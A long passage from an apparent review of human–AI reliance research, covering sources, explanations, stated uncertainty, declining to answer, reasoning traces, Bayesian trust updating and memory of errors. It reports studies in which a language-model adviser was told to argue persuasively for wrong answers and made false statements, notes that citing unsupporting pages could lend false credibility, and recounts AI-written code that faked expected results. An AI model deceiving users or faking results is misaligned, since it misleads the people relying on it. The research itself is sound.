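Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with its wrong answers by 10. In signal-detection terms, d′ rose from −0.33 to 0.15, while the criterion, which reflects the overall tendency to agree, hardly changed. In comments, 45 participants wrote that they disagreed with Theta when the linked pages contradicted it.

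Most participants, however, opened no links (189 of 308). When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Part of that difference may reflect what kind of person opens links. Nearly two thirds of those who opened a link still answered incorrectly.

Participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although only 32% of those answers were right. The researchers took the linked sources from a search assistant, confirmed that they were real and relevant, and found that they tended to be accurate. An assistant that cites pages that don't support its claims could gain the same credibility without giving users a way to catch its mistakes.

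Which format serves users best depends on how often the assistant is right, so an experiment with many wrong answers may favor a format that works less well in everyday use. Users were least likely to be misled by Theta's wrong answers when they saw sources alone, but most likely to agree with its right answers when they saw both explanations and sources. If people behaved the same way regardless of the assistant's accuracy, sources alone would lead to more correct answers only when the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. With an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would get about 74% of questions right with both explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone.

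Contradictions within an answer may be another useful cue. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the difference could come from the three questions involved. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so it is unclear whether people would also have rejected right answers that contradicted themselves.

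An assistant can also express doubt. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, each answer began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and participants' confidence closely followed this wording. The wording alone did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because the experimenters paired every question with every wording, regardless of the model's own confidence.

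To estimate what honest wording would do, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Discrimination then improved for all three models, compared with their ordinary explanations:

| Model | AUC, ordinary explanations | AUC, matched wording | ECE, ordinary explanations | ECE, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
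| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

This is the clearest evidence that a change of wording can help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but it comes from a simulation, and no participant used an assistant that consistently matched its words to its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still an improvement.

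The wording also changed the content of the explanations. When asked to explain why it was unsure, the model sometimes gave reasons against its own answer. One short explanation of a physics problem first cast doubt on option A, which was correct, and then recommended option D. Participants may have been responding to reasons like these as well as to the phrase "I am not sure".

Participants became better at recognising doubtful answers to the multiple-choice questions, but their own answers were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the doubtful ones. By contrast, if the assistant tells the hospital analyst that it isn't sure which column holds the discharge date, she can look at the file or ask the clerk.

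### Which answers people choose to check

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could consult any website or AI tool before answering, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Checking was largely a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened one.

Participants were not detectably more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They did open ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief was a poor guide, since people who held it were more likely to reject the chatbot's right answers as well as its wrong ones. Knowing more about chatbots seemed more useful. Participants who knew more did better when the chatbot was wrong and not detectably worse when it was right.

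People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The paper describes this trust as something participants already had, but the researchers measured it after the six questions. A participant who had just caught the chatbot in two mistakes would probably have reported less trust, so part of the relationship may come from checking affecting trust.

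The number of ordinary websites participants opened had no measurable relation to accuracy. This does not mean that web searches are useless, because the researchers built most of the questions around facts on which websites disagree and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common errors in search results. For instance, the chatbot might name Asian elephants as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Dolphins had done so five years earlier, but the elephant study is more famous, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm the wrong answer.

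Participants who consulted other AI tools got more questions right, but they did no better on questions where they used those tools more than usual. So the advantage may come from the kind of person who seeks a second AI opinion. The sample was also unusual, since most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

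Someone who can't judge an answer can decline to give one. For example, an analyst who doubts the ward 6 figure can leave it out of her report. Most experiments don't allow this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people who could always decline to answer.

All participants saw the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always get them wrong. Some participants worked alone, while others could ask for the model's answer or, in Study 4, saw it automatically. In Studies 2 to 4, the researchers told some participants that they would gain ten cents for each right answer, lose ten cents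 for each wrong one and get nothing for declining.

| Study (participants) | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
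| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to AI almost stopped declining. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests in Study 1a, so the researchers repeated the experiment in Study 1b to rule out a technical problem. From Study 1b on, participants saw answers that the researchers had saved from the model, and the result held.

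Unpaid participants got 27.5% of questions right when they worked alone and 9.2% when they had AI. Since the groups were assigned at random, some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right by themselves, so the AI did more than supply guesses where people would otherwise have left a blank.

People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the unpaid groups averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If we read these ratings as percentages, people without AI were overconfident by about 2 points and people with AI by about 66.

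Payment helped only a little. The researchers had predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three studies. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payment before every question, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 points without AI and 6 points with it. Payment also made people ask for AI answers less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and get more answers right when they had AI. Yet paid participants with AI in Study 3 answered 76% of the questions wrongly. At ten cents a question, this comes to an average loss of about six cents per question, compared with half a cent for paid participants without AI and nothing for declining every time.

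In the experiments, people didn't detect the AI's wrong answers, and having an answer available made them willing to commit to one. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. Someone whose chatbot has usually been right about films has a good reason to accept its answer about a uniform. The experiments therefore don't show that accepting answers is a bad policy with an assistant that is usually right. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the AI is mostly correct.

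The questions were also only somewhat hard for AI. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of them correctly, though all three got the question about which vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy wrong. The size of the effect also depends partly on what else the researchers ask. Without AI or payment, people declined to answer only 17% of questions in Study 2, compared with 32–44% in the other studies. The researchers suspect that having to rate their confidence encouraged people to guess.

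### Judging one's own work with AI

Users also have to judge work that is partly their own. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, 246 people used ChatGPT on law-school admission problems and scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same problems without AI. If they thought that ChatGPT had helped, they were right, but they overestimated their scores by four points out of 20. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* explains that the comparison group came from older data, so the three-point gain is less certain than it would be with random assignment. It also reports that participants had to consult the AI at least once on every problem, so the study excludes users who know when not to use it.

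A second study with 452 people replicated the findings. One was that the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the people with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most, disappeared when people used AI, though it usually appears on this task. Another was that participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This seems to conflict with the finding by Yazan and colleagues that knowledge of chatbots helped when the chatbot was wrong, but the two studies measured different things. A person may be quicker than others to spot a bad answer and still overestimate how many they spotted.

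Many assistants now show a reasoning trace, a written account of the steps leading to an answer. The trace may not match how the model reached that answer. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces help people judge their own work. The researchers gave 559 people ten problems of the same kind, chosen so that the AI got exactly five right. One group saw only the AI's final answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full trace before they could reveal the answer.

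The summaries made people like the assistant more but did not make them better at judging their own answers. Both groups used GPT-5. Average trust was 3.83 out of 5 with summaries and 3.61 without, and people who saw summaries also found the interaction more interesting. But both groups solved about six problems, thought they had solved about eight, and were equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (AUC 0.59).

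People who saw full traces did worse. They solved 5.5 problems on average and thought they had solved 7.9. Some complained about the length, and one asked the model to "dumb it down". But this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but they may have differed in the quality of their explanations or their answers to follow-up questions. The extra step to reveal the answer may also have mattered, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the traces.

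In all three groups, people's estimates of their scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations of about 0.1. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.34, worse than the 0.25 they would have received by rating every answer at 50%.

Enjoyment of the interaction predicted overestimation better than trust did, which the researchers take as a sign that people mistake a smooth experience for good performance. But participants rated their enjoyment after estimating their scores, so some may have enjoyed the session more because they believed they had done well. Participants who said they carefully planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using AI overestimated slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). Asking users whether they check their work carefully is therefore a poor way to find out who judges it well.

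### From one answer to an afternoon's work

These experiments show how people respond to an assistant they have just started using, usually on questions they know little about. At least a third of the answers were wrong in every experiment that tested changes to an answer, and nearly all were wrong in the film experiments. The analyst, by contrast, knows her hospital, and most of the answers she gets may be right. She will have seen dozens of them by the end of the afternoon, and the features that sway people on a first answer may lose their effect by the fortieth. For example, she may start skipping a cheerful opening. She might also learn that the formula is nearly always correct when this assistant says "somewhat sure", which would make the phrase more useful to her than it was to anyone in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

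Some effects could instead grow over a long session. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports that, before the Theta experiment, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then returned to them with follow-up prompts. They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Some had checked sources in the meantime. Others said they were more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, which is weak evidence when the same model produces every answer.

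A convincing answer may also make users less likely to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation or sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask one, compared with 26% when it included both. Theta never replied to these questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking them would have exposed the error. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that confident users narrow their inquiries and leave more of the checking to the AI, and that these choices then shape the rest of the interaction. This claim is theoretical, and testing it would require tasks in which one answer affects the next. Even in the reasoning-trace experiment, where people chatted freely with the AI for most of an hour, the ten problems were separate, so accepting a mistake on one could not affect the answer to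 another.

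## How beliefs change over repeated answers in experiments

After forty answers, the hospital analyst can judge the assistant by its past answers as well as by how its latest one looks. She may have caught two mistakes, or seen ten formulas work in a row. To study the effect of this history, experimenters give each person a series of answers and vary how many are right, when the errors come and whether the person finds out about them.

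### Learning with and without the right answers

In the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. The questions were so hard that people got only about half of them right. The researchers then picked five of these questions for each participant to discuss with an adviser, in five separate conversations. In most groups the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for one of the options as persuasively as it could, whether or not that option was right.

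In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It took the participant's side in two of these conversations and the opposite side in the other two. In the fifth it always took the opposite side, and the researchers recorded how many people came round to its answer. Some groups received feedback, which meant that they saw the correct answer after every conversation. The table gives the share of people who ended the fifth conversation on the adviser's side:

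| Experiment (participants) | Feedback | Adviser right in all four | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420), conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263), AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
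| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned who received it. With feedback, 67% of people sided with an adviser that had always been right and 21% with one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement was lower than in Experiments 1 and 2 because the last question was one that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, whereas in the earlier experiments it was one they had been very unsure about.

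Feedback changed which advisers people believed, but it did not protect them from the wrong advice at the end of Experiment 3. The two conversation groups averaged 44% with feedback and 43% without. People whose adviser had a perfect record were the most likely to give up a right answer when it argued for a wrong one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes more generally that high trust after one answer leads to over-reliance on the next, and low trust to under-reliance.

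Oddly, people learned nothing without feedback, even though they resisted some of the false advice. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of the no-feedback participants who disagreed with it when its answer was right, but only 48% when its answer was wrong. Yet in the last conversation, people who had heard only wrong advice were no more sceptical than people who had heard only right advice. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, a user can doubt several answers without lowering her opinion of the assistant.

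Participants' overall judgements are harder to interpret. After Experiment 2, they rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. Although they never saw the correct answers, they gave 3.0 to the adviser that had always been right in the first four conversations and 4.0 to each of the other two. In Experiment 3, however, these ratings reflected the adviser's record only among participants who received feedback.

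Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. In Experiment 4, the AI adviser persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers, and a perfect record raised its success only to 90%. But 83% leaves little room for an increase. In Experiment 3, where there was more room, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of people who had seen that record confirmed and 38% of those who had not. The planned tests did not cover this comparison, but it suggests that confirmed successes can increase reliance too. An exploratory comparison in Experiment 4 that balanced right and wrong advice also suggests this, because the AI's success rose from 74% to 90%.

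Unlike an ordinary assistant, the adviser in these experiments had permission to lie, and the language models made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer. An assistant that errs by accident may hedge, or correct itself when the user objects. Participants also had no financial reason to be right, and those in the first three experiments were all students at one university.

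The two-choice questions limit the findings as well. If an adviser always picks the wrong option, anyone who realises this can get every question right by picking the other, but an analyst who stops believing the assistant's figure of 5.1 days still doesn't know the right figure. The questions were also so hard that changing one's mind was often sensible. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

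The conversations were also short, averaging 1.2 minutes and about six messages in Experiment 1. Five brief conversations may be too few for people to pick up subtle signs of unreliability that they would notice over hundreds of exchanges. But the feedback was clearer than most users ever get, because it was immediate and indisputable.

Experiments in this area rarely give participants any feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human–AI decision-making, only six of which told participants how their decisions had turned out. It argues that people learn best when feedback is accurate and prompt and they can see features of the task that predict the outcome. An error message from a spreadsheet formula is close to this kind of feedback, unlike a ward manager's complaint that "the numbers look off."

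### How far a belief should move

In Experiment 1, 61% of people sided with an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. This sounds gullible, but whether it was depends on what they believed beforehand and how firmly. Researchers use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, as a benchmark. For a series of right and wrong answers, it gives this formula:

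p = (S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the user's starting belief about how often the assistant is right, c is the number of correct answers she has seen since, f is the number of incorrect ones, and p is how often she should now believe it is right. S is the weight of her starting belief, measured in answers. A weight of 10 means she holds it as firmly as if it came from ten answers she had already checked. Statisticians call this the Beta–Bernoulli model, after the probability distributions that describe the belief and the outcomes.

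Suppose the analyst starts by thinking that the assistant is right 80% of the time, with a weight of 10. She then checks five answers and finds two right and three wrong. Her new belief should be (10 × 0.8 + 2) ÷ (10 + 2 + 3) = 10 ÷ 15, or 0.67. With a starting weight of 2, her belief should fall to 0.51, and with a weight of 40, it should fall only to 0.76.

By the same formula, a participant who started at 80% with a weight of 10 should still think the adviser 57% accurate after four straight errors, so it would be reasonable for her to side with the adviser on a question she knew little about. With a weight of 2, she should think it 27% accurate and pick the other option. Jones and colleagues did not measure how firmly people held their starting beliefs, so we can't tell whether the 61% were too trusting.

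The formula also implies that an error should change a high opinion more than a success does. From 80% with a weight of 10, one error lowers the belief by 7.3 points, while one success raises it by 1.8. A user who seems to react more strongly to errors than to successes may therefore be following the formula exactly. The order of the outcomes should make no difference. Three errors followed by two successes lead to the same 67% as two successes followed by three errors.

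All this assumes that every answer has the same chance of being right. If the analyst's requests get harder during the afternoon, or the assistant gets worse as the conversation grows, she should give recent answers more weight than the formula does.

### Slow learning across three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with this benchmark. The 240 participants used one simulated assistant for three tasks in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, and the assistant was right on 30% of them for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. Participants either answered each question themselves or delegated it to the assistant. Either way, they saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, then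 rated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

To work out S for each person, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe about the assistant if its next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Under the formula, the gap between the two replies equals 1 ÷ (S + 1). For example, replies of 82% and 73% are 9 points apart, which implies an S of about 10.

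People moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. An error that should have lowered their belief in the assistant's accuracy by seven points lowered it by three or four on average. This result depends on people's replies to hypothetical questions, and many people's replies were inconsistent with any value of S. The average change stayed between 0.47 and 0.52 of the correct change when the researchers applied stricter or looser checks, or filled in missing values of S with 5, 10 or 20. But if people overestimate how much one answer would change their minds, the method sets the benchmark too high and makes them seem slower to change their beliefs than they are.

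Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. For every ten points higher a person's belief was at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was about three points higher. The researchers adjusted statistically for the possibility that some people may give high ratings to everything. More directly, when they left people's previous beliefs out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy in one task predicted people's starting belief in the next. Because the order of the tasks was random, this is hard to explain unless experience in one task affected expectations in the next.

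The paper treats carry-over as irrational, on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task, but that standard seems too strict. A system that does well on picture questions is probably better in general than one that does badly on them, so a user who knows nothing else about its travel planning has some reason to expect more of it. Users can still carry over too much. After watching the assistant write twenty working formulas, the analyst may expect it to be just as good at guessing which column holds the discharge date.

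People's beliefs about the assistant's accuracy were the strongest predictor of delegation. The odds of delegating were about 1.7 times as high for people who thought it was 80% accurate as for those who thought it was 50% accurate. Among people with the same belief about the assistant, those who were more confident in their own ability delegated less. The researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so other differences between people may explain part of the link between beliefs and delegation, but the link is still good evidence that overall judgements affect reliance.

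Participants' starting beliefs depended partly on their general tendency to trust automation, which they had rated in a questionnaire before any task. Each extra point on the questionnaire's five-point scale was associated with a starting belief about eight points higher.

### When the reported belief does not move

An average update of half the correct size could mean that people move half as far as they should after every answer, or that they usually don't move and occasionally move a lot. Biswas and colleagues later reanalysed the same ratings to separate these possibilities. After an outcome, 67.3% of ratings did not move at all, and another 9% moved by less than five points. The estimated update was 0.49 of the correct step across all ratings, but 0.95 among those that moved. The researchers use the term "belief update gate" for this division between whether a rating changes and how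 far it then moves.

The 0.95 estimate is based only on ratings that moved. This leaves out the cases in which people reacted least, so the estimate was likely to rise whatever the cause. It therefore doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once something gets their attention. The researchers treat it as a description of the data, not as a learning rate.

A user's belief can also change when the number she reports does not. Suppose the analyst starts at 80% with a weight of 10, follows the formula exactly and rounds her reports to the nearest five. If the assistant then gets five answers right in a row, her belief rises to 81.8%, 83.3%, 84.6%, 85.7% and 86.7%, but she reports 80, 85, 85, 85 and 85. Four of her five reports show no change, although her belief rose after every answer.

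Rounding can't fully explain why some participants never changed their rating in all 30 trials. If the analyst saw the assistant get only three of ten grammar questions right, her belief should fall from 80% to 55%, a change that even a coarse scale would show. Outcomes contradicted these participants' beliefs about as much as they contradicted other participants' beliefs. By the end of a task, their ratings were about 30 points away from the assistant's actual accuracy on average, compared with 21 for everyone else.

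These people may have ignored the outcomes or stopped making the effort to move the slider. Participants had to give four ratings after every question, and they changed their belief ratings a little less often after the third question of a task. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing whether people would change their ratings more if they were rewarded for accurate reporting.

Researchers can also measure belief without a slider by having people bid money. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what that chance was worth to them.

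The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents when the value of the tool fell by 20. Forgetting can't explain this weak response, because participants saw a summary of the results before they bid. Some may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, which would lower bids after both good and bad demonstrations.

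Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complex ones, because two earlier studies had found that failures on easy tasks damaged a system's reputation more. The bids did not clearly differ (23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones). People's ratings of how much AI would help them fell slightly more after easy errors, so ratings and bids may again measure different things.

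### The timing of errors and the recovery of trust

The order of outcomes may matter to people, although it makes no difference in the formula. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) cites earlier work by the same team in which good and bad first impressions affected people's reliance on a system and their understanding of how it worked. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which people instead gave too much weight to the latest outcome. An early error could count for more or less than a late one, depending on which tendency is stronger.

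*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how long the effect of a run of wrong answers lasts. Participants saw 60 questions about made-up facts, each with a simulated AI system's answer and a confidence percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome. Normally the system was right 70% of the time and tended to be more confident when it was right. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but shown with high confidence. The system then behaved normally for the remaining 45 questions.

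After a run of misleading answers, people bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for people who had not seen the run. The researchers then varied the number of misleading answers. After the fortieth question, people who had seen five were still betting less than people who had seen none (5.3 cents compared with 6.8), but their judgement had almost recovered (90% correct compared with 92%). A single misleading answer had no clear effect on bets.

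By the sixtieth question, the five bad answers had lowered the system's overall accuracy only from about 70% to 64%, so the lasting caution looks excessive. But a 5-cent bet shows only that a person is wary, not how accurate they think the system is. Wins and losses were the same size, so someone who only wanted to maximize their winnings should have bet all ten cents whenever they thought their judgement was more likely right than wrong.

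In another version, the misleading answers were limited to either maths or trivia questions. Bets on the affected type fell by 0.9 cents, and bets on the other type fell by 0.5 cents. This fits the carry-over between tasks in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, although here people carried over distrust from errors they had just seen.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that when people followed an AI's advice on one problem and did worse as a result, they relied on it less on the next. They also tended to make larger errors on that next problem, which the paper attributes to the loss of trust. But errors also grew among people who got no feedback, though the increase was smaller and less certain. These people couldn't have known that the advice had hurt them, so lost trust may not fully explain the larger errors.

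Trust recovered more quickly in studies of robots. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's trust ratings fell when a bathing robot first made errors, then returned almost to their starting level even though the errors continued. The paper suggests people may have seen the errors as mild. *When Robots Say No* (2025) followed 38 people after a robot did something to break their trust. Ratings ended at 7.9, nearly as high as before, if the robot had given an explanation, and at 6.2 if it had not.

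These ratings measure general trust, not beliefs about accuracy, so they don't contradict the slow recovery of bets. They suggest that trust can return even when performance doesn't improve. A chat assistant that apologises for a mistake and explains it may have the same effect on the analyst, but neither study tested one.

### Drifting beliefs and longer series

When people don't learn whether the AI was right, their trust in it can rise or fall over time. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people writing with a language model gained 0.11 points of trust per turn on a seven-point scale, and their confidence in their own ability fell by about as much. The rise came mainly from people whose trust was low at the start. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), trust fell over 15 examples, but the decline was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for experimental group.

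*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes two experiments in which participants thought a system had become more accurate over several rounds, although its accuracy had not changed. The first experiment used crowd workers and showed everyone the text samples in the same order. The second had the same result with computer science students and no fixed order. Participants may have grown used to the system, or assumed that it was learning from their corrections.

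In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received an AI's recommendations about whether someone was over 21 but never saw the correct answers. The study found no overall learning in either direction. People's response to each recommendation depended on how confident they already were and whether it agreed with them. An assistant that usually confirms a user's expectations could therefore strengthen those expectations without the user learning how accurate the assistant is.

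Few experiments run longer than the 60 questions used by Dhuliawala and colleagues. One that does is *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), in which people worked with an automated threat detector for 100 trials. It uses a version of the Bayesian formula from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), which gives successes and failures different weights:

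trust = (α₀ + wₛ × c) ÷ (α₀ + wₛ × c + β₀ + w_f × f)

The starting values α₀ and β₀ act like right and wrong answers seen in advance, while wₛ and w_f are the weights of each new success and failure. The analyst's starting belief of 80% with a weight of 10 corresponds to α₀ = 8 and β₀ = 2. If she counts each failure double, her belief after two successes and three failures is 10 ÷ 18, or 56%, instead of the 67% she would reach by counting each failure once. The researchers fitted the weights to each person separately and found three distinct types of trajectory over the 100 trials, so an average curve can hide large differences between users.

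In this model, each new outcome matters less as experience accumulates, and trust stabilizes. But the starting belief can matter for a long time. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people's general tendency to trust automation still predicted their trust after 40 trials, as did the automation's actual reliability. We would expect this from the basic formula, since a starting belief with a weight of 10 still makes up a fifth of the total after 40 outcomes.

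*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) studied participants in three waves rather than in a single sitting. Their confidence in AI-assisted solutions to one complex problem rose from 63.6% to 93.8%. The paper describes this as a move towards over-reliance, because people's ability to solve and check such problems had not improved as much. But if the assistants improved between waves, some of the extra confidence was justified.

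In most of these experiments, no answer depended on an earlier one. In the analyst's session, the formula's result depends on how she counts the faulty join. Suppose she started with an estimate of 80% and a weight of 10, and discovers the faulty join at the thirtieth answer. Her estimate of the assistant's accuracy should then be 92.5% if she counts the join as one error, but 32.5% if she also counts the 24 answers built on it as wrong.

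## What users remember of a session and the patterns they see in it

In the experiments on repeated answers, people usually rated the AI soon after seeing how it had done, so they had little to remember. Suppose, by contrast, that the hospital analyst has made 100 requests over a week, and on Friday a colleague asks how often the assistant is right. She has kept no tally, so she has to judge its overall accuracy from what she remembers.

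### How memory can distort a success rate

An error affects what a user tells her colleague on Friday only if she noticed it, stored it in memory and can recall it then. At each step, she may miss or forget more correct answers than errors, or the reverse. Selective recall means remembering some kinds of outcome, such as striking errors, more easily than others.

Suppose the assistant got 80 of the 100 answers right and the analyst noticed all 20 errors. On Friday she remembers 12 of the errors (60%) and 24 of the successes (30%). Since 24 of the 36 answers she remembers were right, she estimates the assistant's accuracy at 67%, which is 13 points too low even though each of her memories is correct.

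Now suppose she noticed only 40% of the errors and took the rest for successes, so that she saw 8 errors and 92 successes in the week. At the same rates of recall, she remembers about 4.8 errors and 27.6 apparent successes, which gives an estimate of 85%. She still remembers errors twice as readily as successes, but she now overestimates the assistant's accuracy.

If a is the assistant's accuracy, n is the share of errors she notices and k is how many times more likely she is to remember a noticed error than an apparent success, then:

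recalled accuracy = (1 − n(1 − a)) ÷ (1 − n(1 − a) + k × n(1 − a))

With a = 0.8 and k = 2, the two distortions cancel when she notices about 56% of the errors. To tell whether a user overestimates or underestimates accuracy, we therefore need to know how many errors she missed, as well as that errors stick in the mind. Noticing 40% is plausible for hidden errors, since the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Users are much less likely to miss a formula that returns an error message.

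The calculation assumes that the analyst answers by recalling particular cases. She might instead form an overall impression and update it as she works, in which case an error she has forgotten can still affect her answer. Psychologists have found that people make judgements both ways in other settings, but it is unclear which is more common among users of AI assistants.

The recall rates of 60% and 30% are invented, because no published experiment seems to have compared how well users remember an assistant's errors and its successes. Biswas and colleagues cite related work on automation in which users gave visible failures more weight than successes. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler note in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (2025) that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human ones. A harshly judged error may be easier to remember,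 but these findings are about judgement rather than recall.

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, all but one of whom used language models. Thirty-five described fabricated output, and 22 had stopped using the models for particular tasks because the trouble outweighed the benefit. The students often described individual failures. One remembered advice to sterilise frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. Another had accepted AI-written code without noticing anything wrong, then found that a graph stayed the same whatever data went in because the AI had written a function to generate the expected result.

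Selective recall could explain these stories, but so could the interview questions. The researchers asked about moments when the model had made "strange assumptions" and about how trust had grown or worn away. A student who remembered hundreds of unremarkable answers had little reason to bring them up. The interviews cover months or years of use, which no experiment on this subject does, but without records of that use we can't tell how representative the remembered failures were.

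### Remembering who did what

The analyst can hold an error against the assistant only if they also remember that the assistant made it. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested this memory, which psychologists call source memory. The 184 participants each came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. A chatbot helped them with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the sentence had each come from them or from working with AI.

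The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates. Guessing at random would give 50%.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| With AI | Own | 38% | 79% | 80 |
| Own | With AI | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 89% | 79 |

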